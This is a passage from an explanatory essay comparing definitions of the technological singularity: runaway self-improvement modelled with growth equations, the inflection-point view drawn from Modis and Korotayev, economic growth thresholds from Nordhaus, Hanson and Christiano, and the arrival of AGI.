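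When $\varphi$ is above 1, capability becomes infinite after $1/(\varphi - 1)$ years. That is two years for 1.5, ten years for 1.1 and a century for 1.01, so a loop that runs away can still take a long time to do so. It is also hard to tell early on whether $\varphi$ is above 1. Values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give capabilities of 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 after one year, but 1,024, about 22,000 and infinity after ten.

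Economists build $\varphi$ out of two other quantities, using a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. One is $\lambda$, which measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The other is $\beta$, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and $A$ is the efficiency of its software. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and the model reduces to the equation above with

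$$\varphi = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

The process runs away if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that this is really a labour explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. The author treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

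### Two kinds of explosion

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion in a 2019 paper that Cunningham quotes in his collection of definitions. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at all times. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a specific time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

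The equation with $\varphi$ can produce only the second type. It skips straight from steady exponential growth to a finite-time singularity, however slightly $\varphi$ exceeds 1. This is a peculiarity of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the alternative

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A,$$

whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. Its growth rate rises for ever, yet capability never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns leads to the same kind of curve, so his singularity is a Type I explosion. The equation might apply if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others multiplied.

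Some economists have rejected values of $\varphi$ above 1. Sandberg discusses one paper that ruled them out because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. That left steady exponential growth as the only acceptable case. He replied that a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever. It can fit the present and near future well, then fail as factors it leaves out become important. A model that predicts a finite-time singularity must fail before the date of that singularity.

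Human population is a real example. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population grows at a rate proportional to its square, which corresponds to a $\varphi$ of 2. Kremer found that the model fit very long-run population history fairly well. The equation has a finite-time singularity, but actual population growth departed from the curve in the 1970s.

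The model can stay accurate until very close to the date, though. When $\varphi$ is 1.5, capability reaches a million times its starting level about 18 hours before the two years are up. If a physical limit stopped growth there, the model would have been right for all but the last day, and right about almost everything people cared about except where the growth ended.

An infinite $A$ can even be harmless, depending on what $A$ measures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works between mistakes. If this becomes infinite, the system has merely stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, is similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of computer work METR tests, and a system could achieve that while still learning more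 slowly than a person.

### How long each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, each gain has to wait for a training run or a new chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, matters more for a singularity than the size of the gains.

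Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2 \text{ years},$$

so infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If every round adds the same fixed amount to capability, capability passes every finite level before the two years end. If every round instead takes a year, only two rounds fit into two years, and no finite gain per round can produce a singularity, however enormous it is.

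A singularity therefore requires the rounds to take a finite total time and the gains to add up to infinity. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they fail the condition on time. Chalmers's series of shrinking gains fails the condition on gains because the total gain levels off at about 21%, even if each round takes half as long as the last and his machines get through infinitely many generations in two years.

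A minimum time per round removes the singularity. If each round still takes half as long as the last and doubles capability, but no round can take less than a month, the process reaches this minimum after four rounds. At the two-year mark, where the singularity would have been, capability is 32 times its starting level. It then grows exponentially, doubling every month and so multiplying by 4,096 every year, until some other limit stops it.

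According to the paper, there is very likely a minimum length for each round of improvement. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The paper suggests that capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate would then climb as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much higher level once they cannot get shorter, and finally fall as capability approaches a ceiling.

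This is something of a problem for continuous models if people take their dates literally. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that growth could speed up dramatically, because the growth rate keeps rising as long as the rounds are getting shorter.

### Feedback between areas of research

A self-improvement loop too weak to run away in one area may do so if progress in other areas reinforces it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

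A made-up case with two sectors shows how this works. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $H$ the quality of chips, both starting at 1, with

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{0.6}H^{0.5}, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = H^{0.6}S^{0.5}.$$

If chips stopped improving, software's percentage growth rate would keep falling, because its exponent of 0.6 is below 1. The same is true of chips if software stands still. When both improve, they stay equal, so each follows the earlier equation with a $\varphi$ of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and both become infinite after ten years. In general, the test for runaway growth is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of exponents is greater than 1. This eigenvalue is a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops.

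Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The 5% figure is surprising because it suggests that robots need not take over laboratories and factories first.

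The six years are counted from the complete automation of software research, which the simulation assumes, so it does not predict when the singularity will happen. The singularity is also a mathematical one, so by Sandberg's reasoning, something missing from the model must take over within those six years.

### Whether bottlenecks hold φ down

In most industries, $\varphi$ has been too low for growth to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has needed more and more researchers. If AI is an exception, it would have to be because its product can do the research.

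Economists estimate what would happen once AI takes over the research using data from when people did it. If efficiency grows steadily even though ideas are getting harder to find, research effort must be growing too. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals $\lambda/\beta$, which economists call the return to research. If this return is above 1, $\varphi$ will also be above 1 once AI does the research, provided that nothing besides researchers limits progress.

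Neither growth rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, measured by how many times less computing power developers need each year to reach the same level of capability. They come from studies by Gundlach et al., Ho et al. and Whitfill et al., and from a later estimate by Ho. Staff at the leading companies has multiplied by two to three each year, and the stock of AI chips by about 3.3. An older estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. Giving staff growth a third of the weight and chip growth the rest suggests that research effort roughly triples each year. The returns in the last column use that figure.

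| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pretraining, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | All of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times | 2.1 |

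The growth rates are logarithms, so tripling efficiency while tripling effort gives a ratio of exactly 1. The estimates in the first three rows cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so they omit some of the progress. The last column is also rough, because it uses the stock of all AI chips as a stand-in for the chips that laboratories use for research, and nobody has published figures on how much computing power AI systems use while doing research. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, the critical value.

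The need for experiments could raise the threshold for runaway improvement further. Suppose thinking and running experiments each account for half of effective research effort, and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. A 1% rise in the efficiency of AI researchers then adds only 0.5% to total effort, so the return to research must exceed 2 rather than 1. Experiments do use a lot of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of models it released. But we can't tell from this whether better thinking could replace many of the experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

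Another possibility is a spurt of growth that ends because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both necessary for training and that each use half the total computation. If AI makes one of them need almost no computation, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. AI is likely to make the most progress where it can check results easily, as when it speeds up existing code, and less in designing new kinds of model.

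In earlier models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

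The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast people and AI systems get better at dividing up research. If this ability grows as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models are right. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

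This weakens the case for an explosion even if the estimated return to research is well above 1. The estimate comes from a time when, in Trammell's view, laboratories were mostly short of researchers rather than of ways to use them, so it cannot show what happens when researchers are abundant. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

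People who expect an explosion have answers to at least some of these limits. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on chips, which relieves a shortage of experiments, though more slowly than new software would. According to Trammell, AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, which would speed up research even without dividing the work among more of them.

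In a July note, METR (2026) reported that two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems about right. The paper's rough calculation puts the loop below the threshold for now, though it is getting stronger. The larger uncertainty is whether $\varphi$ would stay constant long enough for an estimate of it to be useful. Limits on experiments and on dividing up work would matter most after automation had begun to speed up progress, and revenue growth could counteract them.

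### A loop, an acceleration or a divergence

METR also found that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different strengths of feedback. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use it for any feedback in which AI helps improve AI. Another AI researcher, Nathan Lambert, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark's condition of full autonomy specifies who does the work but not the shape of growth.

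The self-improvement definition needs to require more than a feedback loop. A process with a $\varphi$ of 0.5 has a loop, yet its growth rate falls by five-sixths in ten years. Even a fully autonomous laboratory could follow that curve, so requiring that no people be involved does not fix the definition. Requiring gains to compound helps only if compounding means more than a constant growth rate.

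Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability diverging to infinity in finite time, which is too strict. Their definition excludes the process with monthly rounds that multiplies capability by 4,096 a year. It also depends on what happens over an infinite range of capability, so no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could be the start of a finite-time singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability will always stay finite.

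Acceleration is the best of the three. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining when the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power for training, stay fixed. The inputs have to stay fixed because a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips, which doesn't show that the loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later rounds of development. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so on this reading the singularity could begin unnoticed. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, so a year of impressive new models would not show that the singularity had begun.

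Whether AI capability is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that chess programs can improve linearly in rating while improving exponentially on the underlying measure. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the efficiency of algorithms in units of computing power, but they recognise that efficiency could accelerate while the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not.

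Acceleration also needs a minimum size or duration, or a spurt of a few months would count as the singularity. A single large speed-up is a harder case. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as fast, and it then stays at that speed. The feedback causes no further acceleration after the changeover, but every later year brings what would have been a decade of progress. Most people would say that those later years mattered more than the changeover, and to include them a definition has to specify how fast progress must be.

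## The singularity as an inflection point on a curve

The inflection-point definition places the singularity somewhere on the curve of technological progress, regardless of what produces that progress. But people use "inflection point" for at least three places on a curve. In mathematics, it is where a curve stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards, which on a growth curve is the moment of fastest progress. In everyday speech, it is often the "knee", where slow growth seems to turn into fast growth. It can also mean a break in trend, where one rate of growth gives way to a much higher one. Journalists sometimes use the term more loosely. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes an inflection point beyond which humanity can no longer predict or control technology, which is close to the event-horizon definition.

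### The point of fastest progress

The strict version comes from Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, in which progress speeds up because of a feedback loop. A new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, which means more brains at work on the next technology. Progress will slow as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a time when it is fastest. The Institute called this time the Singularity because it happens only once in human history.

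The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve, which Sandberg uses to model the definition. He supposes that there may be only a finite number of useful facts about nature, and that the rest get harder to find as people discover more of them. If $X$ is the level of technology, $K$ is its ceiling and $g$ is its growth rate far below the ceiling, then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX\left(1 - \frac{X}{K}\right), \qquad X(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)e^{-gt}} \quad \text{if } X(0) = 1.$$

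The yearly gain depends on how much technology there already is and on how much room remains. It is greatest at the inflection point, where $X = K/2$, which comes after $\ln(K-1)/g$ years. With a ceiling of 1,000 and initial growth of 0.5 a year, this takes about 13.8 years, and technology is then gaining 125 units a year. If the ceiling is 10,000 instead, the inflection point comes about 4.6 years later.

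| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| 10 | 129 | 146 | 148 |
| 13.8 | 500 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 18.4 | 910 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

After five years, the three curves differ by about 1%, far less than the error in any real measure of technology. Even after eight years, the gap is only about 5%, although one curve is less than six years from its inflection point and another has none. The height of the ceiling is therefore very hard to estimate from early data.

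An error in the estimated ceiling affects the inflection point's date less than its height, at least when growth is fast. In this example, underestimating the ceiling by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than five years. If growth started at 5% a year instead of 50%, the same mistake would shift the date by 46 years.

"Fastest" here means the most units gained per year. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the start, in this example from 50% a year to 25% at the inflection point. Growth therefore never accelerates in the sense that matters for self-sustaining improvement, which requires the percentage rate to rise. The inflection point also depends on how technology is measured. If researchers used the logarithm of $X$, the curve would bend downwards throughout and have no inflection point.

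The definition gives strange answers when progress doesn't follow an S-shaped curve. If technology kept accelerating for a million years, the singularity would be a million years away, however unrecognisable life had become by then. If a nuclear war ended technological civilisation while progress was still speeding up, the singularity would have been the day before the war. The Extropy Institute avoided the first case by assuming that progress has limits. Sandberg thinks this is plausible for physical resources, since even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time. He finds it less obvious for knowledge or culture.

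The Institute didn't apply its own definition when it gave a date. It reported that the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity was 2035, and supported this with a calculation. It put the brain's raw capacity at about $10^{17}$ bits per second. In 1998, the hundred or so PCs that a company could buy for the cost of an engineer had about one fifty-thousandth of that. With performance for a given price doubling every two years, computers would close the gap in about 32 years, and the total brainpower of people and machines would then jump. This is an estimate of when very fast progress begins, not of when progress will be fastest, which would require some estimate of the ceiling.

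### Looking for the peak in history

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has tried to locate the inflection point from the dates of major events. Sandberg lists him with the Extropy Institute as a proponent of this definition, but Modis does not use the word "singularity" that way. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he uses it for the absurd situation that exponential growth would lead to, in which change comes faster than people can become aware of it. Logistic growth would have an inflection point instead. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) therefore presents a slowdown as the alternative to a singularity. Modis and the Extropy Institute could agree about every event of the next century and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

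For the 2002 paper, Modis collected 13 lists of milestones since the Big Bang, including lists based on Carl Sagan's work and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and one of his own. He grouped their 302 entries into 28 milestones. Complexity has no agreed measure, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all major milestones are about equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap after it, so shorter gaps imply larger jumps in complexity.

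Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these jumps. The logistic curve fitted somewhat better, and put the peak at around 1990. The exponential curve predicted further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, whereas the logistic curve predicted the next one in about 2033. Two decades later, Modis (2022) reported that none of the three exponential milestones had appeared. He concluded that his original findings still held, and expected the milestone after 2033 in about 2078.

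This was a real test, though Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and his later work raises problems for the logistic curve. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14 milestones from human history alone, beginning with the domestication of fire. The last is AI, together with big data and social media, which Modis dates to 2023, ten years before the next milestone forecast by the 2002 curve. The two lists differ, so this doesn't strictly refute the earlier forecast. But the peak has moved from about 1990 to the early 2020s, and the next cluster of milestones is now forecast for around 2050.

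The evidence for a peak is weaker than the quality of the fit suggests. Modis fitted the 2026 curve to the first 13 milestones, and it peaks at milestone 13.71, so every data point lies on the rising side. Even an excellent fit to those points doesn't show that complexity will fall. In his formula, the complexity that AI adds also depends on when the next milestone comes, which nobody knows yet.

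The assumption of equal importance is a bigger problem. People who expect a singularity think advanced AI will matter far more than the steam engine or the printing press did. If AI is ten times as important as Modis assumes, his formula gives it ten times as much complexity for the same gap, and the curve would still be climbing steeply. He describes the method as approximate and mainly heuristic, which seems fair. The method can't settle whether AI is more important than every earlier invention, because it assumes they are all equally important.

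The same milestones also fit a quite different curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's 2002 series and calculated how many milestones there were per year. He found that

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

described the series almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Taken literally, this is a finite-time singularity in 2029. Andrey Korotayev didn't take it literally because of what happened to world population, which followed a similar curve until the 1970s, as in Kremer's model. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had calculated that this curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026, but growth slowed instead. Korotayev therefore read the date in such an equation as a sign that acceleration is about to end, and thought that the slowdown in technology had already begun.

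Researchers who look for this turning point disagree widely about its date. Korotayev put the inflection point for world population and output at 1973. He also cited Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated 1981 from a series of evolutionary milestones, and Alexander Panov, who got 2004 from another. In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev said that a singularity had occurred in 2018, that a new wave of acceleration would begin around 2030, and that its singularity would follow in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. If he is right, the turning point happens more than once, so the strict definition lacks the uniqueness that gave the singularity its name.

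### Why an exponential has no knee

People who say that AI has reached an inflection point usually don't mean that progress is about to slow. They mean that the curve has turned sharply upwards. On an exponential curve, there is no place where this happens. If $x(t) = x_0e^{gt}$, then for any interval $T$,

$$x(t + T) = e^{gT}x(t).$$

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over any interval of the same length, whenever the interval starts. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, grows about a thousandfold every ten years. If one person graphs it in 1990 and another in 2020, each covering the same number of years and scaling the graph to the present level, the two curves will look identical, with a knee in the same place on the graph.

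Modis pointed out that the apparent knee moves into the future or the past when the vertical scale changes. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, an exponential is a straight line and the knee disappears.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made the same point in 2026 about claims that the singularity had arrived. Live Science quotes him as saying that an exponential always looks "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you." He said it is therefore a bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence.

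Seth's argument counts against claims based on how steep the curve looks, but not against every claim of acceleration. An exponential has a constant doubling time, so a falling doubling time is evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. On Korotayev's hyperbola, for example, each doubling takes half the time remaining until 2029. The doubling time would be 19.5 years in 1990 and 4.5 years in 2020, so measuring it would distinguish the two dates, even though the graph looked flat behind and steep ahead on both.

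People could also experience an abrupt change if the curve has no bend. Sandberg describes a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low level. Machines seem to make almost no progress for years, because people barely notice differences among machines far below human ability. The range between an ordinary person and a brilliant one is narrow, so machines then pass through it quickly and keep going.

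Modis tried to find a knee of this kind, which he defined as the time when a growing process begins to have very serious effects on society. He looked at American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population. In each case, he put the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a 14-fold increase. He argued that this much growth in the trends Kurzweil relies on would be too small to cause alarm.

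This estimate is only as reliable as the ceilings it uses. For transistors, Modis required the curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s, without having observed one. He also admitted that choosing when an effect becomes "very serious" is subjective. If the singularity matters because machines can replace people, it would be clearer to name the ability they must reach, as definitions based on AGI do, than to infer it from the shape of a curve.

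### How large a break in trend?

Unlike knees on exponentials, breaks in trend do exist, but most are too small to be a turning point in history. Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

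Hardly anyone would accept April 2024 as the date of the singularity, although this break in trend would put it there if any break counted. There are good reasons to reject that date. The index went from one roughly steady rate of growth to another. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the faster pace had lasted but had not kept increasing. A point on the index also has no fixed value outside the tests, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice as much scientific or economic progress. The finding is good evidence that AI development sped up, but anyone calling it the singularity would have to explain why a near doubling is large enough.

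Economists and forecasters have proposed much larger thresholds, mostly for economic growth. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines the singularity as a time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. Tom Davidson defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Robin Hanson wrote in 2008 that the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, might soon take only a week to a month to double.

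| Threshold | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth, for comparison | about 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson, slower end | 4,096 times as large | 1 month |

These are very different events. An economy growing at 20% a year becomes about six times as large in ten years, while one that doubles every month becomes eight times as large in three months. Hanson based his figure on a history of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate. Farming and then industry each brought a much faster mode, and he argued that machine intelligence could bring another. On his account, a singularity is an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, so there could be several. Growth also doesn't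 have to become infinite, since the economy could settle into its new mode.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a criterion in 2018 to distinguish slow from fast "takeoff", meaning the passage to very powerful AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Suppose growth has been 3% a year and then rises to 5%, 10%, 20% and finally 100%. The economy would speed up noticeably for several years, but takeoff would still be fast because output would have grown by only about 43% over the four years before the final one. If growth instead stayed at 20% for four years before output doubled in the fifth, takeoff would be slow. The criterion depends on which doubling comes first, so it can describe how sudden the change was without naming one date as the singularity.

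An economy can also meet a simple growth threshold just by recovering from a loss. If a war cut world output by a quarter and output then rose by 30% in a year, it would meet a 30% threshold while still being below its pre-war level. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's definition, also in Cunningham's collection, excludes this case by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest previous annual level. None of these thresholds sets a minimum number of years for the faster growth, so a single extraordinary year could qualify.

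The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens to an economy between 19% and 20% growth, but people can check them against published statistics. Their main weakness is that economic output may respond late. If AI systems began improving themselves rapidly inside a few laboratories, the singularity would have started under the self-improvement definition, possibly years before world output growth reached 20%.

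### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus set a threshold and asked whether the economy was approaching it. In an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) observed that faster computers need not make the whole economy grow faster, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food and houses, and producing them takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

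The outcome in Nordhaus's model depends on how easily information can replace everything else, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people and firms respond to cheaper information by shifting their spending towards it, and the fast-improving part of the economy keeps getting larger. If it is below 1, information becomes so cheap that it accounts for only a small share of spending, and the slowest-improving parts hold back overall growth. Nordhaus showed that easy substitution by consumers can raise growth, but that growth without limit requires easy substitution in production.

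He tested the consumer side with American spending and price data for 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Spending generally moved towards the categories whose prices rose, whereas easy substitution should have moved it towards those whose prices fell fastest. An elasticity below 1 would explain this, and it suggests that cheap computing alone will not make growth take off through consumer spending.

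On the production side, *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simulation from the 2015 version of the paper. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital, which includes computers and software, gradually takes a larger share of income, and economic growth accelerates despite a constant rate of innovation. Once growth passes 20%, it meets Nordhaus's definition of a singularity. No AI system in the model designs a better one, so a growth-rate singularity does not require recursive self-improvement.

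The model implies that certain trends should appear well before growth becomes extreme. According to the summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should speed up and the share of income going to capital should rise towards 100%, but productivity growth was slowing. In the 2015 version, four of the model's six predictions had the wrong sign. A commenter on the post counted five tests in the published version that failed and two that pointed to a singularity more than 100 years away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

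The tests are good evidence that the economy was not already on the path his model describes. They are weaker evidence about what AI will do, because they check for a gradual build-up. If AI has little effect on output until it can replace people in most kinds of work, and then has a very large one, the trends would look ordinary until shortly before the break. Another commenter objected that the tests used a fairly small amount of short-term data and depended heavily on one model of technological change. Consistent with the test results, Davidson concluded in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* that economic considerations did not give good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

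### What follows from a peak

Yudkowsky's objection that nothing follows from the strict definition still needs an answer. He added in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition.

The best reply is that the definition can be tested, because progress must slow down after a singularity in this sense. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 1,000, the yearly gain falls from 125 units at the inflection point to about 98 two years later. Researchers with a good measure of technology could detect that drop of more than a fifth quite soon. A logistic curve has an even stronger implication, because its inflection point comes at half the ceiling. Only half of the discoveries have been made by then, as David LePoire puts it in a passage that Korotayev quotes. Someone who says that technological growth peaked in 1990 on such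 a curve must therefore accept a limit on everything that people or machines will ever discover.

The reply answers the charge that nothing follows, but most of its content comes from the logistic curve, not the definition. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, the inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling. A process with several waves can slow for decades and then speed up again, as Korotayev expects in the 2030s. The definition alone implies only that progress will never again be as fast, which a few slower years cannot establish. A forecast that specifies a measure, a curve and a date, as Modis's does, can be tested much better.

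The strict definition also puts the singularity late in the change that most people have in mind. If recursive self-improvement takes hold in year 0 of the logistic example, the singularity begins that year on the self-improvement definition. On the strict definition it comes almost 14 years later, when technology has already reached 500 times its starting level. A 20% growth threshold, applied to technology instead of output, would be met from the start, because growth begins at 50% a year. People using different definitions could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree for years about whether the singularity had begun.

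## The singularity as the boundary between the time before and after AGI

On the AGI-boundary definition, the singularity divides history into a period before AGI and a period after it. The definition depends on what machines can do, so nobody has to decide how steep a curve must be or how much of its successor an AI system must design. The definition has two versions. In the identity version, the arrival of AGI is the singularity. In the trigger version, the arrival of AGI sets off the singularity, which comes later and is usually defined as runaway self-improvement or superintelligence.

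Kurzweil is the clearest example of the trigger version. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 but put the singularity in 2045. By then, he calculated, the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Someone who accepted his forecasts but held the identity version would date the singularity to 2029. Chalmers's argument has the same structure, since he allowed decades between human-level AI and superintelligence. Live Science calls AGI the "primary catalyst" of the singularity and quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who considers the singularity a step beyond AGI.

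Critics of the identity version are easier to find than explicit defenders. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people deliberately "conflate singularity with AGI". Yet of the two versions, only the identity version is a complete definition. The claim that AGI will trigger the singularity is a prediction about causes, which could be wrong. Anyone who makes it still has to define the singularity, and that definition determines its date.

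*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to doubt the prediction. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It treats "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research without people, as a separate category that could arrive before or after AGI. Most well-educated adults could not design a better AI model, so an AGI of this kind would first have to learn how, although thousands of copies could study at once.

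### One term, several boundaries

If the singularity is the arrival of AGI, any dispute about what AGI is also applies to the singularity. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that AGI was already here. By this definition, that would mean the singularity has already happened, but whether he was right depends on what he meant by AGI. In the same month, the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) stated that there was no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

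*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement: performing tasks, replacing paid work, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching people on psychological tests, or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position is to give no yes-or-no answer. To examine how much the choice matters, the paper applied all six to the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the task-performance definition supported the claim. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the other three definitions did not support the claim.

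One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact count means little. The definitions disagree because they measure different things, so better evidence about AI systems will not make them converge. Even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, tasks or conditions. Money can also influence the choice of definition. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

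### Levels, scores and tasks

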